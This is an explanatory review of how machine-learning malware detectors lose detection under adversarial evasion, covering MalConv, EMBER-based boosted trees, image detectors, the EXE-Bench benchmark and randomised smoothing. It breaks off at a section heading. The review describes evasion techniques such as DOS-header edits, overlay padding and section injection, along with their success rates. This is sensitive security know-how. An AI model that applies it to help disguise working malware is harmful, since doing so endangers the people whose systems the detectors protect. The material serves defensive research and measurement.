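# How multimodal and deep-learning malware detectors lose detection under adversarial evasion

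## What a malware detector reads and how a fall in detection is measured

Malware is software written to do harm, such as encrypting a victim's files for ransom or stealing passwords. A malware detector takes a program and classifies it as malicious or harmless. Early detectors searched files for signatures, which are byte patterns that analysts had extracted from captured malware. Park and Yener (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, note a weakness of this approach, which is that a signature can exist only after somebody has caught and studied the malware. A machine-learning detector instead trains on a large collection of labelled files, learns statistical differences between the harmful and harmless ones, and can then judge a file that nobody has seen before.

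Multimodal and deep-learning malware detectors often catch more than 95% of malicious files in ordinary tests, but far fewer once someone has altered the files to fool them. The size of the reported drop depends on what the detector reads, what the attacker is allowed to change, and how the drop is calculated.

### Inside a program file

Windows programs come in the Portable Executable (PE) format. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Windows detectors, describes its layout. The file opens with a DOS header and stub, which are kept only for compatibility with older systems. The PE header and the "optional" header follow, with the metadata that Windows needs to load the program. A section table then gives the position of each section in the file, and the sections hold the compiled code, resources and initial values. Extra bytes, called the overlay, may follow the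 last section. Windows ignores the overlay when it loads the program, but a detector that reads the whole file reads the overlay too.

An Android app arrives as an APK, a ZIP archive. According to *Reduce your app size*, in Android Developers' official documentation, the archive holds the app's compiled code (in a file called classes.dex), resources such as layouts and text, libraries for particular processors, and signature files. It must also hold a manifest, which, according to Android Developers' *App manifest overview*, declares the app's components, the hardware features it requires, the permissions it requests, and the "intent filters" that determine which messages from other software can start a component. An app cannot send text messages unless it requests permission to do so, so malware that runs up a phone bill this way must keep that request in its manifest.

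### The kinds of evidence

One program thus offers several kinds of evidence, which researchers call modalities or views. The simplest is the raw bytes. A neural network receives the file as a long sequence of numbers from 0 to 255 and learns its own patterns from them. A byte image shows the same numbers as grey pixels, one per byte, and a network designed for photographs classifies the image. The image detector in *EXE-Bench* receives every program as a 256 by 256 pixel image.

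Other detectors use measurements that experts chose. The standard set for Windows, known as EMBER features, covers header fields, the functions that a program imports from system libraries, the size and entropy of each section (entropy measures how random the bytes look), the frequency of each byte value, and counts of strings such as web addresses (Košťál and Jureček, 2026, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*). These features form a vector of the same length for every program. The vector had 2,381 entries in the second version of the feature set and has 2,568 in the third, which *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced.

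Android detectors mostly use long lists of yes-or-no entries. The best-known list, from a detector called Drebin, records whether an app contains a given permission, network address or API call (a request to a function of the operating system). A contest described in *DeepTrust* (2025) used a version with 1,461,078 entries, only a small fraction of which are "yes" for any one app.

A detector can also examine how a program's code is structured. Software first disassembles the program, translating its machine code into readable instructions. It then builds a graph of which functions call which (a call graph) or which blocks of instructions can follow which (a control-flow graph). This process takes time and can run into problems, so *EXE-Bench* leaves out detectors that depend on it.

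All of these are forms of static analysis, because they judge the file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in an emulator or a sandbox, which is an isolated and monitored environment, and logs its behaviour: API calls, changes to files, network traffic and new processes. This can expose malware that downloads or unpacks its harmful part only after it starts. However, a sandbox run follows only one path through the program and stops after a time limit, and some malware recognises the sandbox and withholds its harmful behaviour, as Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) describe in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. Behavioural analysis also often takes several seconds per file, while a static model takes a fraction of a second. Static features remain a usual first line of defence because they take little computation to extract, as *More Is Never Less* (2026)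 observes.

A detector that uses several modalities must combine them to reach one verdict, a step called fusion. Early fusion joins the measurements from all modalities into one input and trains a single model on it. Drebin is a simple example, with permissions, API calls and network addresses in one vector. Intermediate fusion uses a separate network to condense each modality into a learned summary, then combines the summaries in further layers. Late fusion runs a complete detector on each modality and combines only the detectors' scores or votes.

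Fusion detectors combine modalities in the hope that an attacker who disguises one kind of evidence will leave another intact. This depends on how separate the modalities are. Adding a section to a Windows file, for instance, changes the raw bytes, the byte image and several EMBER features at once.

### The decision threshold

Most learned detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as "malicious". A lower threshold catches more malware but raises more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Developers usually fix the false positive rate first, often at 1%, by setting the threshold so that the detector flags one harmless file in a hundred. They then report the share of malicious files that the detector flags.

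The choice of false positive rate affects measured detection even before any attack. According to figures that Košťál and Jureček cite, the original EMBER classifier caught more than 98.2% of malware at a false positive rate under 1%, but about 93% at a rate under 0.1%. At a 1% rate, a company that scans a million harmless files gets 10,000 false alarms, and Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%. Their baseline model caught 94.48% of malware at a 1% rate.

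The threshold also affects how easy evasion is, because an attacker only has to push a file's score below it. A stricter limit on false alarms raises the threshold, so the score has less far to fall. A very lax limit would make robustness trivial, since a detector that flags every file never misses malware. The contest in *DeepTrust* prevented this by excluding every entry with more than 1% false positives before measuring robustness.

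### Why a program is harder to alter than a picture

An adversarial sample is a malicious file that someone has altered so that a detector classifies it as harmless, while it still does what it did before. The idea came from image recognition, where tiny changes to the pixels can make a network misclassify a photograph. A pixel and a byte are both numbers from 0 to 255, and any change to a pixel yields another valid picture. But Park and Yener explain that changing one byte in a program's code can alter a function's argument or produce an invalid instruction, and the program may then no longer work.

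An attacker can make larger changes to a program than to a photograph. Changes to a photograph must be too small for the eye to notice, but nobody looks at a program's bytes that way, so an attacker can add megabytes as long as the program still runs. Attackers therefore prefer to add material that never executes, or to change parts of the file that Windows ignores. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that bloating a file this way can shift almost any static feature.

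In a yes-or-no feature list, an attacker can change a "no" to a "yes" by adding code or a declaration. Changing a "yes" to a "no" is much harder, as the text-message permission showed, because it may mean removing something the malware needs.

No general procedure can decide whether an altered program still does the same thing as the original. Researchers therefore either make only changes that should preserve its behavior by design, or run both versions through a set of tests and compare the results. The strength of a claim that altered malware "still works" depends on which method they used.

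### Changing the numbers or changing the program

Many published attacks change only the features extracted from a program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gave the standard formulation of the distinction between these feature-space attacks and problem-space attacks, which change the program. Let $z$ be a program and $\varphi$ the procedure that extracts its features, so that the detector's input is the vector $x = \varphi(z)$. A feature-space attack searches for a change $\delta$, subject to some limits (for example, that features may only be added), such that the detector classifies $x + \delta$ as harmless. It produces a feature vector, not a program. A problem-space attack searches for a transformation $T$ of the program such that the detector classifies $\varphi(T(z))$ as harmless.

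Such a transformation has to meet four conditions. It must use only modifications that the attacker can carry out, and it must preserve what the program does. The result should look plausible to a person who inspects it and should survive routine clean-up, such as the removal of dead code.

The easy attack produces a feature vector, $x + \delta$, that in general cannot be translated back into a program, because many different programs share the same feature vector and some vectors correspond to no working program. Even getting close to $x + \delta$ can introduce unwanted features. To add one API call, for example, the attacker also has to supply valid parameters and import whatever the call depends on, and these additions may register as features. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features, $\eta$, and the detector's input becomes $x + \delta + \eta$. The side-effect features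 can make the file look more or less harmless, and the attacker usually cannot compute them in advance.

They also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding limits. If no permitted change to the feature values fools a detector, no permitted change to the program will. The converse does not hold, so a feature-space attack that succeeds 90% of the time shows that the model has a weakness but does not show how many working programs could exploit it.

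### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate which change will lower the score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's output, but papers differ on what that output includes. *EXE-Bench* counts an attacker who sees the scores as black-box, while *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), an attack on Android detectors, allows only the verdict. An attacker who sees scores can tell after every attempt whether the last change helped, but one who sees only verdicts can't tell until the file gets through. Researchers use "grey-box" for anything between white-box and black-box, so the word needs a definition each time.

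In a transfer attack, an attacker without good access to the target detector develops evasive files against a substitute and then tries them on the target. The evasion rate can fall sharply between the two. Košťál and Jureček cite an attack generator that got 53.84% of its files past the EMBER classifier it had trained against, but only 11.41% past MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes. A low evasion rate in a transfer test may therefore mean that the target is robust, or only that the attack transferred poorly.

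Adaptive attacks give stronger evidence than non-adaptive ones because the attacker optimises against the detector under test, including its defences. Attacks can be adaptive to different degrees. In their most informed attack on their three-layer system, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues fitted the altered files to its signatures and static model, but not to the behavioural layer behind them.

Every test also sets an attack budget, whether stated or not. The feature-space track of the *DeepTrust* contest measured detection with 0, 25, 50 and 100 altered features. McFadden and colleagues gave their attacker 20 queries per file, and the *EXE-Bench* team allowed up to 500. *EXE-Bench* also measures budgets in bytes and combines detection across them into a single robustness score. An evasion rate after 20 queries is not directly comparable with one after 500.

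### One attack, several headline numbers

Suppose a detector scans 1,000 malicious files and catches 950, a detection rate of 95%. An attacker then alters those 950 files, and 760 of the altered versions evade detection, an evasion rate of 80% (760 out of 950). The detector still catches the other 190, so its detection rate over all 1,000 files falls from 95% to 19%.

If the test also includes 1,000 harmless files, and the detector judges 990 of them correctly both before and after the attack, its accuracy, the share of correct verdicts over all files, falls from 97% (1,940 of 2,000) to 59% (1,180 of 2,000). This looks much milder than the fall in the detection rate to 19%, because accuracy also counts the harmless files, which nobody attacked.

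The more harmless files a test contains, the stronger this effect becomes. For a realistic mix, McFadden and colleagues use data in which about 10% of apps are malicious. If the example had 9,000 harmless files instead of 1,000, with the same false positive rate of 1%, accuracy would fall only from 98.6% to 91%. Many papers report the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision (the share of flagged files that are malicious). F1 doesn't count harmless files that pass correctly, so it tracks the fall in detection more closely than accuracy does.

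| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 19% |
| Evasion rate, among files caught before | – | 80% |
| F1 score, with 1,000 harmless files | 96.9% | 31.7% |
| Accuracy, with 1,000 harmless files | 97% | 59% |
| Accuracy, with 9,000 harmless files | 98.6% | 91% |

The most informative way to compare detectors under attack is to report the detection rate before and after, with the false positive rate held fixed. An evasion rate alone doesn't show how much malware the detector caught before the attack, or which files the rate was calculated over. The example counted evasions only among files that the detector had caught, which is common practice. *Tarallo* (2025), which attacks a detector of run-time behaviour, first discarded the malware that the detector already missed, leaving 2,708 files. McFadden and colleagues kept only malware that every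 detector in the comparison had caught. This makes the comparison between attacks fair, but the resulting figure excludes the malware that each detector missed without any attack.

A high evasion rate can overstate the fall in detection if the detector already missed many of the files before they were altered. Košťál and Jureček report that 98.35% of the altered files in one of their two collections evade the EMBER classifier, and 92.20% in the other. But the classifier caught only 42.1% and 73.4% of the malware in the two source collections before alteration, and Košťál and Jureček deliberately kept files it had missed, for variety. Detection in the first collection could therefore fall by at most about 42 percentage points.

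## MalConv: a neural network that reads raw bytes

MalConv classifies a Windows program from its raw bytes alone, without a disassembler or a list of expert-chosen measurements. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, had the network learn its own features to avoid writing and maintaining code to extract them. Such code can be long and specialised because malware often breaks the rules of the file format, and it needs updating as malware authors change their habits. But a program can run to a couple of million bytes, and Raff and colleagues knew of no earlier network that had classified sequences anywhere near that long.

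### From two million bytes to one score

MalConv reads at most about the first 2 million bytes of a file and ignores the rest. Shorter files are padded to that length with filler symbols.

A lookup table then replaces every byte with eight numbers, called its embedding, which the network learns during training. Raff and colleagues used embeddings because using the byte values directly would imply that byte 65 is more like byte 66 than like byte 200. Bytes with close values don't necessarily have similar meanings, since the same value can be a letter in one part of a file and part of an instruction in another.

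Next, the network divides the file into consecutive windows of 500 bytes and runs 128 filters over them. Each filter gives each window a number, which is high if the window contains the pattern that the filter has learned. This convolution is "gated", meaning that each filter computes two values for a window and uses one to scale the other. If filter $i$ computes $a_{i,t}$ and $b_{i,t}$ on window $t$, its output is

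$$h_{i,t} = a_{i,t}\,\sigma(b_{i,t}),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes $b_{i,t}$ into the range from 0 to 1. A gate near 0 silences the filter on that window.

Global max-pooling keeps only each filter's highest output over the whole file, $m_i = \max_t h_{i,t}$, and discards the position where it occurred. The last layers turn the resulting 128 numbers into a probability that the file is malicious.

Max-pooling suits Windows programs because it lets the network recognise a pattern anywhere in the file, and the contents of these programs can come in almost any order. Only the DOS header has a fixed place. The network uses wide windows to limit memory use. Raff and colleagues also tried networks with up to 13 convolutional layers, which did worse. When they tried classifying a file in separate chunks, accuracy reached up to 95% but was often only 65–80% on new data.

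Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, point out that at most 128 of the 4,195 windows in a full-length input can influence the score. This is a weakness because an attacker who adds enough bytes can supply some of those 128. However, bytes added at the end can only raise a filter's maximum, not lower it, because they leave the file's own windows unchanged (apart from the last, partly filled one). Padding therefore can't remove the signs of malware that the filters have found, so it has to trigger filters whose high values count towards "harmless".

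Raff and colleagues trained MalConv on 400,000 files, half of them malicious. On 77,349 test files, it reached a balanced accuracy of 90.9% (the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless files it classified as harmless). Its AUC was 0.982, so a randomly chosen malicious file scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time.

Many earlier researchers had taken their harmless files from a clean installation of Windows, and models trained on such data learned to recognise Microsoft files rather than harmless ones. Raff and colleagues trained on files from an antivirus company instead, and kept the Windows installation for testing. A similar problem appears in the 2026 experiment below.

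### Why MalConv became the standard target

*Bytes to Threats* (2026), a paper on a newer byte-reading design, credits MalConv with pioneering the approach. A trained copy came out with the EMBER dataset, so researchers can all attack the same model. MalConv also suits white-box attacks, because an attacker can calculate how a neural network's score responds to each part of the input, which isn't possible with a collection of decision trees. It also provides a clear comparison with detectors that use expert-chosen features. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020), a survey of practical attacks, compares it with a classifier that uses the EMBER feature set. Habit now plays a part too. Kozák and Jureček (2025) included MalConv in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* because it was a default target in the attack tools they used.

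### The early attacks

In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues added bytes to the end of malicious files, in the overlay. Their white-box attack used the network's gradient, which shows how the score responds to small changes in the input, to choose byte values that would lower the score. With 10,000 added bytes, under 1% of the input, 60% of the files evaded detection. Adding random bytes instead had little effect.

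The MalConv in this experiment was weak. Kolosnjaji and colleagues trained their own copy on half of a collection of 13,195 files, and it caught only 84.7% of malware before any attack, with large swings between training runs. It also read 1 million bytes instead of 2 million. They acknowledged that the small dataset and the shorter input may both have made evasion easier. They picked their 200 test files at random from those small enough to pad and don't mention checking that the network caught these files before the attack, so the 60% may include files it would have missed anyway.

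Their measurements showed a much larger gradient for the first bytes of a file than for later ones, so changes near the beginning should move the score more. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues followed this up in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019), using an attribution method, which divides the network's score among the input bytes. They found that MalConv relied on the obsolete 64-byte DOS header. Windows still needs the two-byte marker at the header's start and the four-byte pointer at its end, which leaves 58 bytes for an attacker to change. Changes to the DOS header alone got 52 of 60 malicious files past MalConv, an evasion rate of 87%. Even allowing for the small sample, the true rate was probably above 75%.

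Other attacks had even higher success rates. Kreuk and colleagues, according to the summary by Kozák and Jureček, misled MalConv 99% of the time by injecting up to 1,000 bytes into unused parts of the file. Song and colleagues reached 97.7% with reinforcement learning. Their program tried changes such as adding sections, renaming them, or appending content from harmless files, and learned by trial and error which ones tended to work. It then removed any unnecessary changes.

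Attacks of the same type can have different success rates, however. Another reinforcement-learning attack, with a similar set of changes, got only 13.3% of its files past MalConv but 68.6% past a decision-tree model.

Suciu and colleagues had already encountered this in 2018, when they tried to repeat the padding attack of Kolosnjaji and colleagues. None of their altered files evaded detection. One known difference was the filler after the end of a file. Suciu and colleagues used a special symbol, while Kolosnjaji and colleagues used the byte value 0. Suciu's group also noticed that some of the added bytes kept cycling through the same values.

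Suciu and colleagues then tried a simpler version that calculates the gradient once and adjusts all the added bytes together. They tested it on three copies of MalConv, using 400 malicious files that the network had caught. With 10,000 added bytes, the evasion rate was 1% for a copy trained on about 8,600 files, 33% for the public EMBER copy, and 71% for a copy trained on 12.5 million files. The copy with the most training data was the easiest to fool. They suggest that a model trained on more data learns more about sequences of bytes, which makes a single gradient calculation more useful to the attacker. The copy trained on the fewest files had overfitted, and its gradient gave little useful information about how to change the added bytes.

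### A newly trained MalConv in 2026

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, studied a complete security pipeline in which MalConv is an optional first filter for new program files and language models sort the alerts at the end. The file-scoring experiments used 184,103 Windows files. The malware came from SOREL-20M, a public collection, with the oldest files used for training and the newest for testing. The harmless files came from software built with open-source compilers and related tools.

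The newly trained MalConv detected 99.92% of the test malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Canale then applied the published attacks, in memory, to 1,000 malicious files that MalConv had detected and measured how many evaded it.

| Change to the malicious file | Earlier evasion rates | Canale's test |
|---|---|---|
| Random bytes at the end | 0% (Suciu and colleagues) | 0% |
| Bytes from harmless files at the end | 1–9% with 10,000 bytes (Suciu and colleagues) | 0–1% |
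| DOS header only | 87% (Demetrio and colleagues) | 0.1% |
| 1 KB of optimised bytes at the end | – | 2.6% |
| 10 KB of optimised bytes at the end | 60% (Kolosnjaji and colleagues), 0% (Suciu and colleagues) | 16.8% |

The header attack worked on one of 1,000 files. The strongest attack, white-box padding with 10 KB, would lower the detection rate only from 99.9% to about 83%.

The header attack still worked in 2025. Kozák and Jureček ran it against the MalConv supplied by default with the attack tools, and 93% of the altered files evaded detection. The two copies of MalConv had the same architecture, so the difference in results must come from how they were trained or how the tests were run.

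#### What the attribution explains

Canale explains the failure of the header attack with an attribution test, which multiplies each part of the input by the gradient of the score at that point. In Canale's copy of MalConv, the body of the file, which a header attack doesn't change, received 86% of the total weight, and the DOS header received 0.8%. This fits the earlier finding by Demetrio and colleagues that changing the header fooled their copy of MalConv, which relied on the header.

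The percentages are less conclusive than they look, though. The DOS header makes up less than 0.03% of a 235 KB file, the median size in one of Canale's other tests, so a 0.8% share would still give each header byte about thirty times the average weight. The method also measures the effect of small changes to the original input, while an attacker can replace a byte with any other value.

The first 4 KB of each file, which include the headers, were enough to classify the files as well as the whole file did. The start of the file therefore held plenty of information, even though most of the weight fell on the body. The attribution shows which bytes affected the score, but it doesn't show that the network needed those bytes or that the start of the file was safe from a broader attack.

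It also doesn't explain the padding results, since padding changes neither the header nor the body. The max-pooling step is more relevant. Ten kilobytes fill about 20 windows, which must produce enough "harmless" evidence to outweigh everything the filters found in the original file. That is harder if the network is already very confident, and Canale's copy probably was, because its training data made the task unusually easy. Even a simple count of how often each byte value occurs separated the malicious and harmless files with an AUC of 0.990.

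#### A detector that had learned the compiler

Canale also tested MalConv on 3,634 harmless files built with Microsoft's compiler, a toolchain missing from the harmless training files. MalConv gave 18% of them a score above 0.999. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it flagged 29.9% of them, compared with 0.09% of harmless files from familiar toolchains. When the threshold was set high enough to flag no more than 1% of the unfamiliar files, MalConv caught no malware. A decision-tree model using EMBER features still caught 99.2% under the same limit.

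The network had therefore learned to distinguish toolchains as well as malware. Raff and colleagues had warned about models that treat "from Microsoft" as a sign that a file is harmless, and this network seems to have made roughly the opposite mistake.

This may also help explain why the attacks failed. If the network treated traces of an unfamiliar compiler as evidence of malware, it would still detect the malware after padding or a few changes to the DOS header, because neither removes those traces. The detection would then have little to do with the file being malicious. Canale didn't test this connection, so it remains a guess, but it would fit both the low evasion rates and the false alarms.

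A larger training set is a less convincing explanation. Canale's copy was trained on far more data than the one Kolosnjaji and colleagues attacked, but in the experiments of Suciu and colleagues, more data made MalConv easier to fool. The choice of attack matters too. Canale ran the gradient-based padding for 20 steps, the same maximum that Kolosnjaji and colleagues used, but didn't try the one-step version that had reached 71% or the reinforcement-learning attack that had reached 97.7%. The low figures show that some well-known attacks transfer badly to a newly trained MalConv, but not how it would hold up against an attacker who tailored a new method to it.

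### Samples made for one detector seldom fool another

Many organisations use several detectors, so it matters whether a file altered to fool MalConv also fools the others. Suciu and colleagues found that such files almost never fooled even a second copy of MalConv trained on different data, with at most 2 of 400 evading it.

Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, tested how adversarial samples transfer between three very different detectors: MalConv; a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) trained on EMBER features; and ssdeep, which compares a compact fingerprint of a file with those of known files. They withheld file headers from MalConv and the random forest because of the earlier finding that networks could rely on headers too heavily.

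Their attack altered the program's code by replacing instructions with equivalent ones or moving code to a new section, until the file fooled the chosen detector or the attack had no changes left to try. They targeted each detector in turn, then tested the altered files on all three. The table gives the detection rate before and after the attack.

| Detector under attack | MalConv | Random forest | ssdeep |
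|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv (2,765 files) | 80.1% → 38.2% | 77.1% → 73.8% | 100% → 97.1% |
| Random forest (1,148 files) | 84.3% → 84.3% | 60.1% → 46.3% | 100% → 95.8% |
| ssdeep (1,889 files) | 80.7% → 81.0% | 84.8% → 74.8% | 100% → 16.5% |

The attack on MalConv more than halved its detection rate but lowered the forest's by only about 3 percentage points. Files made to fool the forest did not change MalConv's detection rate. Files made to fool ssdeep lowered the forest's rate by 10 points, the largest drop for a detector that wasn't the target. The starting rates differ between rows because the attack tool couldn't process every file for every detector.

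These results support combining detectors. Salman and colleagues tried a majority vote on 606 malicious files that the tool had processed in all three attacks. The vote caught 94.4% of them before the attack on MalConv and 76.4% after it, while MalConv's own detection rate fell from 75.7% to 39.8%. Flagging a file whenever at least one detector flagged it caught at least 98.7% of the malware under every attack, but it also flagged 39.6% of the harmless files even before anyone had altered them, mostly because of the forest's false alarms.

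The experiment's setup favoured the majority vote somewhat. The ssdeep database already contained the fingerprints of the original test files, so its initial 100% detection rate was guaranteed. ssdeep is useful for recognising slightly altered copies of known files, but it would have much more trouble with malware that nobody had seen before. Because ssdeep's vote was almost certain to be right in this experiment, only one of the other two detectors had to agree with it to produce a correct majority.

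The attacker in this experiment also targeted one detector at a time. Someone who knew about the vote could optimise a file against all three together, which Salman and colleagues didn't test. They argue that such an attacker would have to change the program more heavily, and that heavy changes can reveal the attack. To check the second claim, they trained a model to tell original files from altered ones, and found that substantial changes could reveal the technique behind them.

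## Thirty Windows detectors under the same attacks

Published evasion rates for MalConv run from 0% to 99%, partly because each team trained its own copy on its own data and used different attacks. In their benchmark, Ponte and colleagues removed most of these differences by training 30 static detectors on the same files and testing them on malware altered by the same three methods.

Ponte and colleagues could obtain 749,986 of the labelled programs in the 2017 EMBER collection, slightly more than half of them malicious, and used 80% for training. They set the threshold for six of the detectors to flag 1% of harmless files. They did not adjust the other 24, which are "certified" detectors that decide by majority vote.

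### What the detectors read

Only one of the 30 detectors uses features that experts chose. It applies boosted decision trees to EMBER features, following a design that Anderson and Roth (2018) published with the EMBER dataset.

The feature list has a fixed length, but a program can import any number of functions with any names. Anderson and Roth solve this by hashing, which uses a fixed formula to assign each imported function to one of 1,024 slots. Two functions may share a slot. Imported libraries get another 256 slots. The list records byte frequencies as proportions of the file because the file's size has its own entry. The first version of the list had 2,351 numbers.

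A decision tree applies a series of tests to these numbers, such as whether a section's entropy exceeds some value, and ends in a leaf that holds a score. Boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. The detector adds the trees' scores and converts the sum into a probability. Anderson and Roth used 100 trees with 31 leaves each, which gave fewer than 10,000 adjustable values, compared with about a million in MalConv. On the same data, with both detectors flagging under 1% of harmless files, the trees still did slightly better, detecting over 98.2% of malware compared with MalConv's 97.3%.

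Anderson and Roth call their dataset relatively easy. A file counted as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products flagged it, and as harmless only if none did, so the dataset leaves out doubtful cases. This helps explain why almost every detector in the benchmark scores above 0.9 before any attack.

Five more detectors learn directly from a file's bytes. MalConv reads the first 2 million bytes. *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification* (Coull and Gardner, 2019) examines another, BBDnn, in detail. BBDnn reads only the first 100 KB but has five convolutional layers to MalConv's one. Its first layer covers 11 bytes at a time, and each later layer combines the patterns found by the previous one. This preserves some information about the patterns' relative positions, which MalConv discards.

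Coull and Gardner traced BBDnn's strongest responses to the parts of the files that triggered them. Filters in the first layer responded to the names of imported functions and to common instruction sequences. The network as a whole responded to features such as an invalid checksum or a signing certificate, so it had learned some of the features that experts choose by hand.

AvastConv and NGramConv read about the first 500 KB of each program. AvastConv has four convolutional layers, while NGramConv has a single layer that uses short filters to approximate counting short byte sequences. The fifth network, ResNet18, comes from image recognition and takes each program as a grayscale image.

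### Three attacks and one robustness score

Ponte and colleagues used 5,000 programs from the EMBER test set for the attacks. They chose only unpacked programs, because altering a packed program, whose contents are compressed or encrypted, might break it. The files date from the same period as the training data, which favours the detectors.

One attack replaced the contents of the DOS header. Another inserted up to 4,096 bytes between the headers and the first section. The third, GAMMA, added 5 to 50 new sections with content copied from harmless programs. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) introduced GAMMA with a penalty that kept the added content small. The benchmark dropped the penalty so the attack would add as much as possible, and some files grew by megabytes.

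In all three black-box attacks, the attacker could query the detector up to 500 times per file and kept the variants that lowered the detector's score. Ponte and colleagues then tested every altered file on all the other detectors.

To compare attacks of such different sizes, they measure each alteration by its edit distance, $d(x, x')$, which is the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the original file $x$ into the altered file $x'$. The detection rate of a detector $f$ at budget $\epsilon$ is

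$$DR_\epsilon(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[f(x'_i) = 1 \;\text{and}\; d(x_i, x'_i) \le \epsilon\right],$$

where $D$ is the set of files altered within that budget. The bracket counts 1 if the detector still flags the file and 0 otherwise. (The set has to change with the budget. If $D$ always held every altered file, the formula would count a heavily altered file as missed at small budgets even if the detector flagged it.)

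Plotting $DR_\epsilon$ against $\epsilon$ gives a curve that shows how detection changes as the alterations grow. The robustness score is the area under this curve, divided by the largest edit distance in the whole experiment:

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} DR_\epsilon(f)\,d\epsilon.$$

The score ranges from 0, for a detector that catches no altered files, to 1, for one that catches them all. The area is approximate because the attacks supply only some points on the curve.

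| Detector | Input | F1 before attack | Robustness score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn | first 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | first 2 MB | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| NGramConv | first 500 KB | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| ResNet18 | 256 by 256 pixel image | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| AvastConv | first 500 KB | 0.78 | 0.01 |

The first five detectors have almost the same F1. Under attack, the boosted trees and BBDnn keep most of their detection, while the others lose nearly all of it. F1 also depends on false alarms, and R averages the detection rate over all sizes of alteration, so the trees' scores don't mean that detection fell from 99% to 80%.

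The benchmark's overall ranking averages F1, R, a speed score and a score for performance on newer files. The boosted trees come first with 0.86 and BBDnn second with 0.85. Even without attacks, the detectors do much worse on newer files. On unaltered files dated 2019 to 2022, the average F1 was 0.78 for the trees, 0.67 for BBDnn and 0.52 for MalConv.

### Why the trees held up and the pictures did not

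Ponte and colleagues attribute the trees' robustness to the expert knowledge built into their features. They didn't test which features mattered, but the feature list suggests a mechanism. Adding sections to a program changes its size, number of sections and byte frequencies, but it doesn't remove any of the functions the program imports, and it leaves many header fields unchanged. A tree that relies on those imports and header fields gives the same output after the attack.

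The byte frequencies are easier to distort because they are proportions. If an attacker adds 9 MB of harmless content to a 1 MB program, nine tenths of the measured bytes come from harmless software. This may be why the trees lose their lead over BBDnn once the added content reaches a few megabytes.

The image detector failed even against the two smallest attacks. A network like ResNet18 is designed for images such as photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually show the same object. To make a picture of a program, software cuts its sequence of bytes into rows and stacks them. If each row holds 256 bytes, the pixel below a given byte comes from 256 bytes later in the file and may be unrelated to it. A different row width would place a different byte there. Two bytes that are next to each other in the file can also end up at opposite edges of the picture.

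Inserted content also tends to form a solid block in the image, and Ponte and colleagues think these blocks disrupt the network's filters. They advise against using image detectors in practice.

Ponte and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for BBDnn's score, which is that the network reads only the first 100 KB of a file. GAMMA can add sections whose content lies beyond that point, so the attacker can add megabytes without changing the network's input.

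A short input can't be the whole explanation, because AvastConv and NGramConv read a quarter as much as MalConv but have lower robustness scores. The 2020 survey *Adversarial EXEmples* tested the same five-layer architecture as BBDnn and found that every attack worked well on MalConv, but only those that moved content worked well on the deeper network. The survey suggests that the deeper network resisted the other attacks because it keeps track of where patterns occur.

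The attacks that succeeded in 2020 are a reason to be cautious about BBDnn's rank. They inserted bytes near the start of the file, well inside the first 100 KB, and needed to change only about 2% of the input against most of the detectors. An attacker who knows how BBDnn works has no reason to put the harmless content in a part of the file that the network doesn't read.

### Smoothing and its guarantees

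The other 24 detectors are versions of MalConv, BBDnn, AvastConv and NGramConv with a defence called smoothing. A smoothed detector classifies many partial or damaged copies of a file and takes a majority vote. Smoothing is meant to provide a certificate, a guarantee that no alteration up to a certain size can change the verdict on that file. The certificate doesn't cover larger alterations.

#### Random deletion

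Randomised smoothing damages the copies at random, either by deleting bytes or by replacing them with a filler symbol. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, worked out the guarantee for deletion. Suppose that an attacker overwrites $r$ bytes, and that the detector deletes each byte of a copy with probability $p$. All $r$ altered bytes disappear with probability $p^r$, and the remaining copy is then the same as if nobody had touched the file. The attack can therefore change the share of votes for "malicious" by at most $1 - p^r$. If that share was $\mu$ before the attack, the verdict is safe as long as

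$$\mu - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound covers inserted and deleted bytes. The detector can sample only some of the possible copies, so it estimates $\mu$, and the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

Even if the detector deletes 99.5% of all bytes and classifies every copy as malicious, the formula guarantees protection for at most 138 bytes. In the main experiment with MalConv, the median guarantee was 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file, and accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raised the median to 688 bytes but lowered accuracy to 83.7%.

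A guarantee of this size has some value. Huang and colleagues ran a large set of malware signatures on a sample of files and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes each, so an attacker could evade most of those signatures with a very small change. But GAMMA can add thousands of times as many bytes.

#### Voting by chunks

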